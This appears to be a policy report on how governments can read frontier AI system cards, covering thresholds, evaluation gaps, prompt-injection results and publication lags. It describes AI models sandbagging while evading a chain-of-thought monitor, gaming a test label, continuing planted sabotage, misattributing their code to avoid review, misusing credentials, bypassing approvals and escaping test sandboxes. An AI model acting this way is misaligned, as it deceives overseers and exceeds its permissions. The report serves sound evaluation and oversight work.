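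OpenAI starts from the hypothesis that the main obstacles for an expert attacker include coming up with the idea and designing the pathogen. It is still developing four attack scenarios to refine this hypothesis, and has not published the details of three earlier scenarios for novices because they might help an attacker. Readers have to trust that OpenAI and the experts it consulted picked the right obstacles.

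The company then uses four tests, in which the model must predict laboratory results. Perhaps the closest to the threat uses data from academic researchers, who measured how well three little-known bat coronaviruses enter cells through ACE2, a protein on the surface of cells, using the ACE2 of 35 mammals. Astra had to predict and rank measurements that OpenAI held back. The researchers had not published their data, so the model could not have memorised the answers, but outsiders cannot repeat the test either. OpenAI acknowledges that the task is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands in for. None of the four tests requires an original idea, although OpenAI lists ideation among the obstacles.

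Astra scored 0.42. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trained without the usual refusals, scored 0.45, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43. The reader has to trust that OpenAI brought out the model's best performance on this test. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or extra training might raise them.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a different test and to hide it, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when instructed to, but it is not evidence that Astra sandbagged on the coronavirus test.

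The threshold for concern was 0.75. OpenAI says this figure was difficult to set and was based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It does not report how much the experts disagreed or what a model scoring 0.75 could do that a model scoring 0.6 could not. Astra scored far enough below the threshold that these omissions do not matter much yet. It came closer on another of the four tests, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

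OpenAI concludes that Astra is not Critical because it crossed none of the four thresholds, but does not state how many it would have to cross. SecureBio's results, which appear a few pages later, are more worrying. Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested to produce designable proteins within the task's limits. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks on evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be practical. OpenAI does not explain how, if at all, these findings affected its verdict.

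At the High level, how a developer scores refusals can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI has a set of 60 questions on practical knowledge that usually only people with laboratory experience have. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below the experts' 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90 per cent. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the calculation, and Anthropic runs some of its tests on a helpful-only version. The results below come from SecureBio's virology questions, which both developers use.

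| Tester and model | Refusals | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No credit | 55.8% | 31% (estimated 80th percentile of experts) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Counted as correct | 63.1% | 31% |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra before release | Left out | 57.8% | None given |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Some tests in this group used a helpful-only version | 58% | 22.1% (average expert) |

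Both models clear both thresholds easily, so the differences don't affect the verdict on either. They would affect a weaker model, such as a small open-weight one. A model that scored 25 per cent would count as notable by Anthropic's standard but fall below OpenAI's. A regulator who borrows a threshold from a card should find out where the developer got it.

For novel weapons, Anthropic relies more on judgement. A model meets its second threshold, CB-2, if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a weapons team would otherwise need. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists'. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of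 the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was still below the threshold because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, relies on several of the same weaknesses. These reasons are sensible, but no test result would have forced Anthropic to conclude the opposite. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's verdict on the next model in the series but complained that the company had not said what higher number would have changed it.

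### What the completeness scores measure

Several groups of researchers have scored this kind of documentation. Mamirov and colleagues built an automated system that searches the web for a model's documents. Three language models then vote on whether the documents cover each topic in detail, mention it or omit it. The topics are worth 100 points in total, including 25 for safety evaluation and 20 for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80 per cent, and most developers scored below 60.

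The biggest gaps were in safety. The 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deception, 124 on hallucination and 116 on child safety, with each topic worth four points per model. The scoring weights are open to dispute, because a developer earns four points for describing the model's architecture but only one for publishing the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

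The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, has very different results. In its 2025 edition, developers averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and xAI scored 14. The two projects differ so much on xAI because Mamirov and colleagues mainly check which topics a model's documents cover, while the index covers a company's conduct more broadly, including where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and what happens after release. A figure such as "80 per cent transparent" is therefore of little use to a minister who doesn't know who produced it and what they counted.

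Neither score measures whether a test is any good. OpenAI's Astra card describes a test, used for earlier models, in which the model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that there was exactly one right answer. While reading transcripts, OpenAI found that some versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true", and it has now retired the test. A card could describe this test fully and earn full marks for completeness despite the flaw. OpenAI could find the flaw because it had the transcripts, which outsiders generally don't have.

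A perfect score can mislead in the same way. Astra got 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects the model remembered some of the answers from training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a later one. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, so the improvement is real, though the 100 per cent may overstate it.

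STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, comes closer to what an expert reader needs. Its criteria cover how a test relates to the threat, how developers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, and how humans did on the same task. OpenAI's tests for novice threats would meet these criteria fairly well. For one of them, the company reports that scientists wrote 156 questions about 52 laboratory procedures and that 12 other experts took the test for comparison.

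OpenAI's tests for expert threats would do worse, because the company gives no human scores for any of the four. Anthropic gives a human comparison for one of its tests at that level, an RNA modelling and design task that 57 specialists had also attempted. But STREAM too is a reporting standard, so a developer could meet every criterion with a well-described test that has little to do with building a weapon.

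*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether others could repeat the tests that developers and outsiders report. It covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 per cent of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had provided 16.6 per cent of these settings and developers none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that its database did not capture, so the true figure for developers may be above zero.

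More important for a government that wants a second opinion, the study also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. A single score from a developer's card is therefore an uncertain guide to what another tester would find, even if reported honestly.

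### What a ministry abroad looks for

An education ministry in Peru that wanted to put a chatbot in schools would find some relevant evidence in the Astra card. OpenAI tested how the model treats users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. But OpenAI reports these results by type of harm and does not state the language of the conversations. If most were in English, the ministry cannot assume that Astra would behave the same way in Spanish, let alone Quechua.

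Anthropic writes in the Fable 5.1 card that the quality of the model's output varies by language. The section on multilingual performance, about two pages near the end of the capabilities chapter, uses two tests of knowledge and reasoning, GMMLU and MILU, the second of which covers Indian languages. A model can answer exam questions well in Hindi and still respond badly to a suicidal user who writes in Hindi, but the chapters on harmful requests, child safety and mental health have no section on language. The scoring system of Mamirov and colleagues has no item for language either, so a developer could get full marks without testing its safeguards in any language other than English.

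The ministry also needs to know whether the product it buys is the one that the developer tested. OpenAI runs most of its safety tests on the model without the product's extra safeguards, which helps researchers, but no ordinary customer uses the model in that form. In its tests of office work, OpenAI also compared results with and without instructions to ask for approval before important actions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of cases without the instructions and 8.0 per cent with them. For Astra, the rates were 3.4 per cent without them and 3.0 per cent with them. OpenAI's users get these instructions by default, but a contractor that builds a government service on the bare model may have to write its own.

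The same problem arises at Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where every conversation starts with safety instructions, than it did without those instructions. With Fable 5, the customer may not get an answer from the model named in the contract. The safeguards pass some queries to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

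Access can also depend on the customer. *path to astra*, a post OpenAI published before the release, said that a group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A national cyber agency that reads about Astra's ability to find flaws cannot assume that its own account will have that ability. Products also change after launch. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally described. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier which version, filters and standing instructions it will get, and ask again when any of them changes.

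Information on data handling is even harder to find. The Fable 5.1 card explains how Anthropic gathered its training data, down to the behaviour of its web crawler, but a ministry is more likely to worry about what happens to the text its staff enter. According to Mowshowitz, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The launch page for the latest model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on this topic. A procurement team that reads only the system card could easily miss such a condition.

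Safeguards can raise questions about data. OpenAI now monitors all cases in which outside customers have Astra use software tools. An automated system inspects the model's reasoning and actions as they happen and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. This makes the product safer, but it also means that OpenAI's system examines the work Astra does on, say, patient records. A health ministry would need to know in which country this happens, how long the company keeps the records and when an employee may read them. The Italian and Australian restrictions on DeepSeek, which were based on such questions, suggest that for some decisions the privacy terms matter more than the system card's chapter on biological weapons.

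### Open-weight models

Most long system cards come from companies that do not release their models' weights. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card of some kind, and 75.2 per cent had some safety information, but only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable-use policy.

The safety figure is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords. They found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for 256 models. Their search would count a model whose developer merely wrote that users must not build weapons, as well as one whose developer had tested it carefully. Where they looked more closely, they often found general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it or how it had failed.

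The amount of safety documentation varied most by developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while those for the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Qwen accounts for 19.2 per cent of the 500 models, so this gap is large in practice. Alibaba has a usage policy but does not mention it in the model cards or licences. A model's popularity made no difference to how much safety documentation it had.

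Models from DeepSeek, France's Mistral and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss series appeared among both the thinly and the thoroughly documented, so this is not simply a difference between American and Chinese companies. Meta and Google were also publishing weights, so a developer can release an open model and still write a proper card. The fairest comparison is between open models from different companies. Comparing a 200-page card for Claude with a short Qwen file mostly shows the difference between a flagship product that its maker sells and controls and a model that anyone may take and alter.

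Even a good card would not solve the problem those alterations create. A local company may take an open model, train it further on its own data and sell the result to a ministry. The extra training can weaken the original safeguards. Chae and colleagues also found that developers seldom disclose in a standard way that they trained a model on another model's output, so the buyer may not know the source of its behavior. They propose a safety card that would record this training history and how the developer tested the model. Until suppliers provide such information, a ministry that buys an adapted model should ask for the original model's name and any tests done after the changes. It can also run its own tests on the exact copy it will deploy, using the languages of its staff and citizens.

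## How accurately do system cards present their own evidence?

In June 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, analysed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged the models from what their developer had written, as most governments have to. When CAISS published the results, both models were still switched off because of the US export order, so Norwegian researchers could not have tested them through an ordinary account. CAISS studies AI systems as they become part of national infrastructure, according to Simula's *CAISS* page. It is a research centre rather than a regulator, but its analysis is close to what a ministry's technical advisers might produce.

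### The Norwegian analysis

In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Michael Riegler, who leads the centre's work on AI safety, and five colleagues compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They say they wanted to judge the documentation, not the models. Such a comparison can reveal that a developer has stopped reporting a topic, or that a summary doesn't match its tables. It is much less likely to reveal a wrong number, because the reader has no second measurement to check it against.

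CAISS found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or its own scoring methods, and others on very large amounts of computing power or on settings that the public API does not offer. The centre also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data and the model can answer from memory. Mythos 5 was less safe than earlier models in several respects. Anthropic reported this, but CAISS's most serious complaint was that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

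The centre found similar limitations in the OpenAI and Google cards, including comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, although Anthropic apparently disclosed less about contamination than it once had. In August, CAISS concluded that nobody should treat system cards as independent safety assurance, and that organisations need their own tests for high-risk uses (Simula's *State of AI in Norway*).

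### Checking the criticisms against the card

Anthropic does not appear to have replied in public, but a reader can check most of the criticisms against the card itself.

Simula reports that UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. That figure comes from a single test, in which AISI gave each model the record of a research job that the model had supposedly already begun to sabotage, then observed what it did next. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1 per cent for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When AISI set the job without planted sabotage, Mythos 5 never compromised the research. Simula's summary omits the fact that the figure applies only to jobs with planted sabotage, so anyone who read only the summary would think the model more dangerous than AISI found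 it.

The result still matters because, as AISI noted, a model in real use might misunderstand what a user wants, begin something harmful and then fail to stop. But Anthropic gives the result less prominence towards the front of the card. The alignment chapter prints AISI's conclusions at length, with the figures. The chapter's list of key findings gives no figures and adds that Anthropic does not find the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous". The executive summary omits the result and describes Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". In its launch post, Anthropic told customers that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

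None of these statements is false. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is based on about 1,450 test scenarios, and a good average can include one bad result. But the national agencies that wrote about Mythos Preview in April mostly cited announcements and blog posts, and an official who relied on such sources here would have seen no sign of AISI's finding.

CAISS's criticism is strongest on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Anthropic introduces its results by calling Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model", and in the executive summary it cites a record result on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. The results of the other tests were less favourable. The figures below show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

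| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 100 tries | 4.8 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Coding, no extra safeguards | 0.45 | 0.0 | 7.03 |
| Operating a computer, no extra safeguards | 0.82 | 0.43 | 7.14 |
| Web browser, no extra safeguards | 29.7 | 5.9 | 31.5 |
| Web browser, safeguards in use at release | 6.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Web browser, updated safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

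Most customers never had access to Mythos Preview, so for them the relevant comparison is with Opus 4.8. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, should resist attacks much better than Opus 4.8 when it writes code or operates a computer. But in a browser, with the safeguards in use at release, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. A ministry that wanted an assistant to read web pages for its staff would draw opposite conclusions from the headline and the table. Anthropic planned to introduce the updated safeguards, which would remove the problem, but had not yet done so.

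The record cited in the executive summary also comes from the least demanding kind of test: Gray Swan's benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. A page after reporting this result, Anthropic warns that fixed collections "can provide a false sense of security" and turns to tests in which the attacker adapts.

The criticism is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic mentions the regression in the executive summary. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately throughout in 54 per cent of cases, against 70 per cent for Mythos Preview. With margins of error of 14 and 13 points, chance could explain the difference, but the company's reviewers judged the new model slightly weaker too. Anthropic also says in the summary that new standing instructions for the model on its website largely dealt with the problem. They raised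 Fable 5's score from 58 to 96 per cent, though API customers do not get them by default. Even on the website, they did less to stop the model from endorsing self-harm as a way of coping.

CAISS also objected to a background measure that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without notice to users. Anthropic had limited how well Fable 5 helped people build frontier AI models, and wrote in the first version of the card that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Two days later it changed the system so that an Opus model handles such requests and the user is notified. The export order came the day after that, so the criticism was already out of date when Simula published it, although it had been accurate at launch. An outsider who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research in those two days would have tested a deliberately weakened model, and could have known this only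 from the card.

The complaint about reproducibility fits the experience of outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that independent evaluators had no public access to Mythos 5 and that Fable 5's safeguards interfered with their tests. When a question sent through the API was flagged, the tester received a refusal and could either score it as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, fell back on Opus 4.8 for roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index. Mowshowitz found that the biology filter caught a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions. Two honest testers could therefore publish different scores for the same product, and neither could confirm Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.

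### How a correct figure can mislead

A developer decides which tests to run and which results to put first. Models tend to look better on single questions, for instance, than in long conversations. Anthropic reports that the bare version of Fable 5 gave a harmless answer to 99.34 per cent of single risky prompts about suicide and self-harm, but handled only 58 per cent of long conversations appropriately. The two tests are scored differently, but a card that included only the first would give a very different impression. Simula, the Norwegian centre, found the same problem when it tested 21 other models with a simulated user who kept insisting, and reports that the models often began with a correct answer and abandoned it under pressure.

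The way a developer counts successful attacks also matters. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on Mythos 5 had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while an attacker with 100 tries had a 4.8 per cent chance. In the coding test, only 0.45 per cent of attempts worked, but at least one attempt succeeded in 8 of the 40 scenarios. A school worried about stray malicious web pages might use the lower figure, but a tax authority that expects persistent attackers should use the higher one.

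Scores also depend on how much computing effort the model is allowed to use. Attacks on Opus 4.8's coding work succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time when it could reason before acting and 17.44 per cent of the time when it could not. More effort does not always help. Anthropic had to correct the card because Fable 5 did best in a simulated vending-machine business at "high" effort, not at "max". A government that buys a cheaper setting than the one in the card may get a model that is less capable and less safe.

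Many of the alignment scores come from other Claude models. In about 2,900 test sessions per model, Mythos 5 itself or a version of Opus 4.8 without refusals played the investigator, and Mythos Preview graded the behaviour. If the models share a blind spot, the grader may pass behaviour it should flag. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to Anthropic's previous card. It argues that the card was in places more reassuring than its evidence justified, but does not claim that the model was unsafe.

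Anthropic has a partial answer to the concern that Claude graders favour Claude models. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and UK AISI ran a smaller, public version of the audit, with one grader model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos 5 again scored about the same as other recent Claude models and better than competitors' models. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the scores, although graders from all three companies could still miss the same things.

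Repeated testing can make a passed test weaker evidence that a model is safe. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide further training. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad model in ten. A developer that tests a single bad model has a 10 per cent chance of being fooled. If it keeps adjusting and retesting the model without fixing the underlying problem, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 65 per cent. The developer then releases the version that passed. Nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic kept adjusting the model until a version passed, because Anthropic had not stated how it decided when to stop.

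Anthropic says its alignment tests for Mythos 5 do not reuse prompts, software or detailed scenarios from training, except where the system card notes otherwise. This makes it harder for the model to learn the tests directly. But Anthropic also tested the model throughout the later stages of training, and it can still select for versions that pass, even if it never trains them on the tests. Outsiders would need to know how many versions failed, and what Anthropic changed after each failure, to judge how much evidence the final pass provides.

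### The tested model and the released model

A model changes during training, and developers save copies called snapshots along the way. In the card, Anthropic says its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Many of the exceptions concern the most dangerous abilities. Expert testing and trials on biological and chemical weapons, and the automated tests for known biological weapons, used an earlier version without the usual refusals. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final model, but expected the relevant abilities to be "broadly similar".

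Even this version showed some reluctance. Anthropic reviewed a sample of 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and found two in which this version planned not to try too hard to get dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' checks. Anthropic could not tell whether the reluctance had made the answers worse, so a low score on such a test might understate what the model can do.

Other testers had different versions. AISI tested a pre-release copy of Mythos 5 for sabotage, but used the released versions of the comparison models. Anthropic's own alignment tests mostly used Mythos 5 without Fable's safeguards. A shorter round of about 440 investigations tried to provoke misuse on Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 took over in more than half of the conversations. Fable looked less open to misuse than other recent Claude models, but that result is for two models and a filter combined.

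### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety tests are meant to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, and they do this poorly if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

Anthropic gives an example in which Mythos 5 found a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. The prescription was about to go out automatically, with no pharmacist on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the test was probably scoring, and decided to alert someone without interfering. That may well be the right response, but the test cannot establish whether the model would do the same if it thought a patient was really waiting for the pills.

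AISI measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed them pairs of records, one from real use and one an artificial copy, and asked which was which. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Opus 4.7 was right 60 per cent of the time, Mythos Preview 72 per cent, Opus 4.8 78 per cent and Mythos 5 84 per cent. Yet when AISI ran its sabotage test without asking this question, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. AISI attributed this mainly to new methods for making tests realistic, which need data that Anthropic does not offer to ordinary customers. It also warned that a model may recognise a test and act on that knowledge without mentioning it in writing.

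Anthropic tried to detect when the model recognized a test without saying so by examining its internal activity. One method looks for patterns associated with being tested, and another translates the activity into short passages of text. Using these methods and questioning the model afterwards, the company found high rates of evaluation awareness across its main alignment audit, with the lowest rates in scenarios based on its engineers' real coding sessions. The methods agreed only weakly on which scenarios the model had recognized as tests, so Anthropic does not have a reliable figure for how often this happens.

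Anthropic then suppressed three internal patterns related to testing and repeated 200 of the scenarios, favouring those in which models often mentioned being tested. Suppressing one of the patterns made Mythos 5 mention tests less often and misbehave more. It accepted more claims of authority that it could not verify and bypassed a required approval more often. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. So did suppressing patterns unrelated to testing, although some of those came close to the first pattern's effect on misbehaviour. Help with weapons stayed rare throughout. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to be hiding extreme misbehaviour in the settings it tested. The experiment supports that limited conclusion, but also gives some reason to think the ordinary scores are slightly too good.

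Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Andon Labs, a testing company, had Fable 5 run the simulated vending-machine business against other models. Fable was the only one to propose fixing prices, which it described as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It also reasoned that it could avoid paying one customer because the customers were not real. It is unclear whether Fable would behave this way in a real business. A government should treat such results as a warning, but it cannot correct a card's scores by assuming that every error makes the model look better than it is.

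In June, Anthropic was also confident because earlier Claude models had behaved in use much as its tests predicted. Its later documents are more cautious. The August Risk Report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

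### Reasons to trust a developer's account

Those incidents are also evidence of candour, because a company that cared only about appearances would probably not have disclosed them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, the library of AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). It published them within ten days of OpenAI's disclosure and urged other companies to do similar reviews.

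The June card also includes plenty of unflattering findings. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. In a test, the model used another employee's access token after noting that this was "ethically questionable". The executive summary also warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers who want biological or chemical weapons. CAISS took its evidence of safety regressions from the card. The centre objected to the card's emphasis, and its published summary does not accuse Anthropic of inventing or hiding a result.

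Anthropic had an AI model, Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview judged the draft fair, but noted that Anthropic had withheld some detail for competitive reasons. It also noted that staff had expected decisions made to improve other things to cause some of the regressions, and that the draft did not explain those decisions. Anthropic found the review slightly too positive, given the concerns the model had listed. An endorsement from the developer's own product is weak evidence, but without the review outsiders would not have learned that some regressions were foreseeable.

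Corrections are another good sign. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card in April, Anthropic removed an Opus 4.6 quotation that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the group's latest report. OpenAI's correction of Astra's health scores was more important for buyers. A developer that dates and lists its corrections makes its mistakes easy for critics to count. But it can correct only the errors that someone notices, and outsiders are better placed to notice a misattributed quotation than a faulty test.

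False claims can hurt a developer. Customers quickly find out if a model cannot do the work its developer advertised, and outside evaluators with early access, such as AISI and METR, can contradict a false safety result. California's frontier AI law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These pressures make fabrication unlikely, but they do much less to stop a developer from leading with its best benchmark, because every figure in the card can still be accurate. They also do not help with problems that the developer has not found. Anthropic already had the records of the three break-ins, but it discovered the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

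## When do the documents arrive?

An accurate system card can still reach a government too late to be useful. Whether it does depends on what the government is preparing for, because a developer's staff and selected customers use a frontier model before its public release, and the developer keeps changing the model afterwards.

A developer first uses a new model internally. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gives examples of its employees using Mythos 5 for research and engineering, along with reports from a pilot. The developer may then release the model only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At general release, any customer can use the model. The system card, any government test report, and each later change to the model or its safeguards have their own dates.

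The documentation lag is the number of days from a model's general release to the publication of its system card. If a developer releases a model on 1 May and publishes the card on 10 May, the lag is nine days. The lag is negative if the card came first. A model that never goes on general release has no lag, however long outsiders wait to learn about it. The lag also doesn't measure when anyone reads a document. For example, the Isle of Man's cyber centre missed an AISI evaluation that had been public for three days.

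### The late cards of 2025

Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, the date given by its version number (03-25). At the White House in 2023, Google had promised to publish a safety report with every major release that advanced the state of the art, and it had made similar promises to the G7 and at the Seoul AI summit. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published one, according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

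Governments waited longer for the evidence that mattered most to national security. The first card was six pages long and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". Google had added results on these capabilities by 9 May, 45 days after the release, in an updated version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The public, including any attackers, had been using the model for weeks by then. The model had reached Google's alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, a result that a national cyber agency would have wanted in March. Google sets this threshold well below the level it considers dangerous so that it has time to respond. It planned to test its models more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

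*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. Part of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Google treated the earlier versions as previews, and had promised a detailed technical report only once the final version was generally available. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. That definition is better for a government, because a fraudster can use a preview as easily as a finished product.

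Other developers also published late or not at all. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI's card for Deep Research, a research tool, came out weeks after the product. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. The argument has some force for national security, because an attacker could use the stronger models. But a ministry that bought GPT-4.1 had no safety report on the product its staff were using.

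A document published on time can still lack the relevant evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' documentation, covers a 22-page technical report that contains nothing on safety evaluations.

### Lags in 2025 and 2026

| Model | General release | First card covering it | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Positive |
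| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | Undefined |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (May version) | 6 May 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | None of its own at release | Undefined |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | None; restricted release 7 April 2026 | April 2026 | Undefined |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
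| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | Release notes at launch | 0 for the notes |
| Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | In the days after 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Slightly negative |

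The large American developers seem to have become more punctual. The five general releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between June and September 2026 all had a card by the day of public release. California's frontier AI law may have contributed, since it requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. But these twelve releases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often cards are late.

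Astra's lag depends on what counts as its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives 3 September as the release date, but only selected enterprise customers got the model that day. ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Most users could therefore read the card for a few days before they could use the model.

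GPT-5.4 Pro is an exception to the recent pattern of cards arriving on time. OpenAI released it with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a LessWrong essay. Readers objected that Pro might be a more powerful system rather than a better model. The essay was reworded but kept its recommendations, because misuse depends on what the whole system can do. The same reasoning applies to governments, because their citizens use the whole system.

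An outsider can easily get the lag wrong from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, because it gives only a single "published or updated" date for each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the date is 27 June 2025, which implies a lag of 94 days instead of 22. The page is more useful for recent models. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July. The first two have cards with that date. The cyber model has no entry of its own, although another card may cover it.

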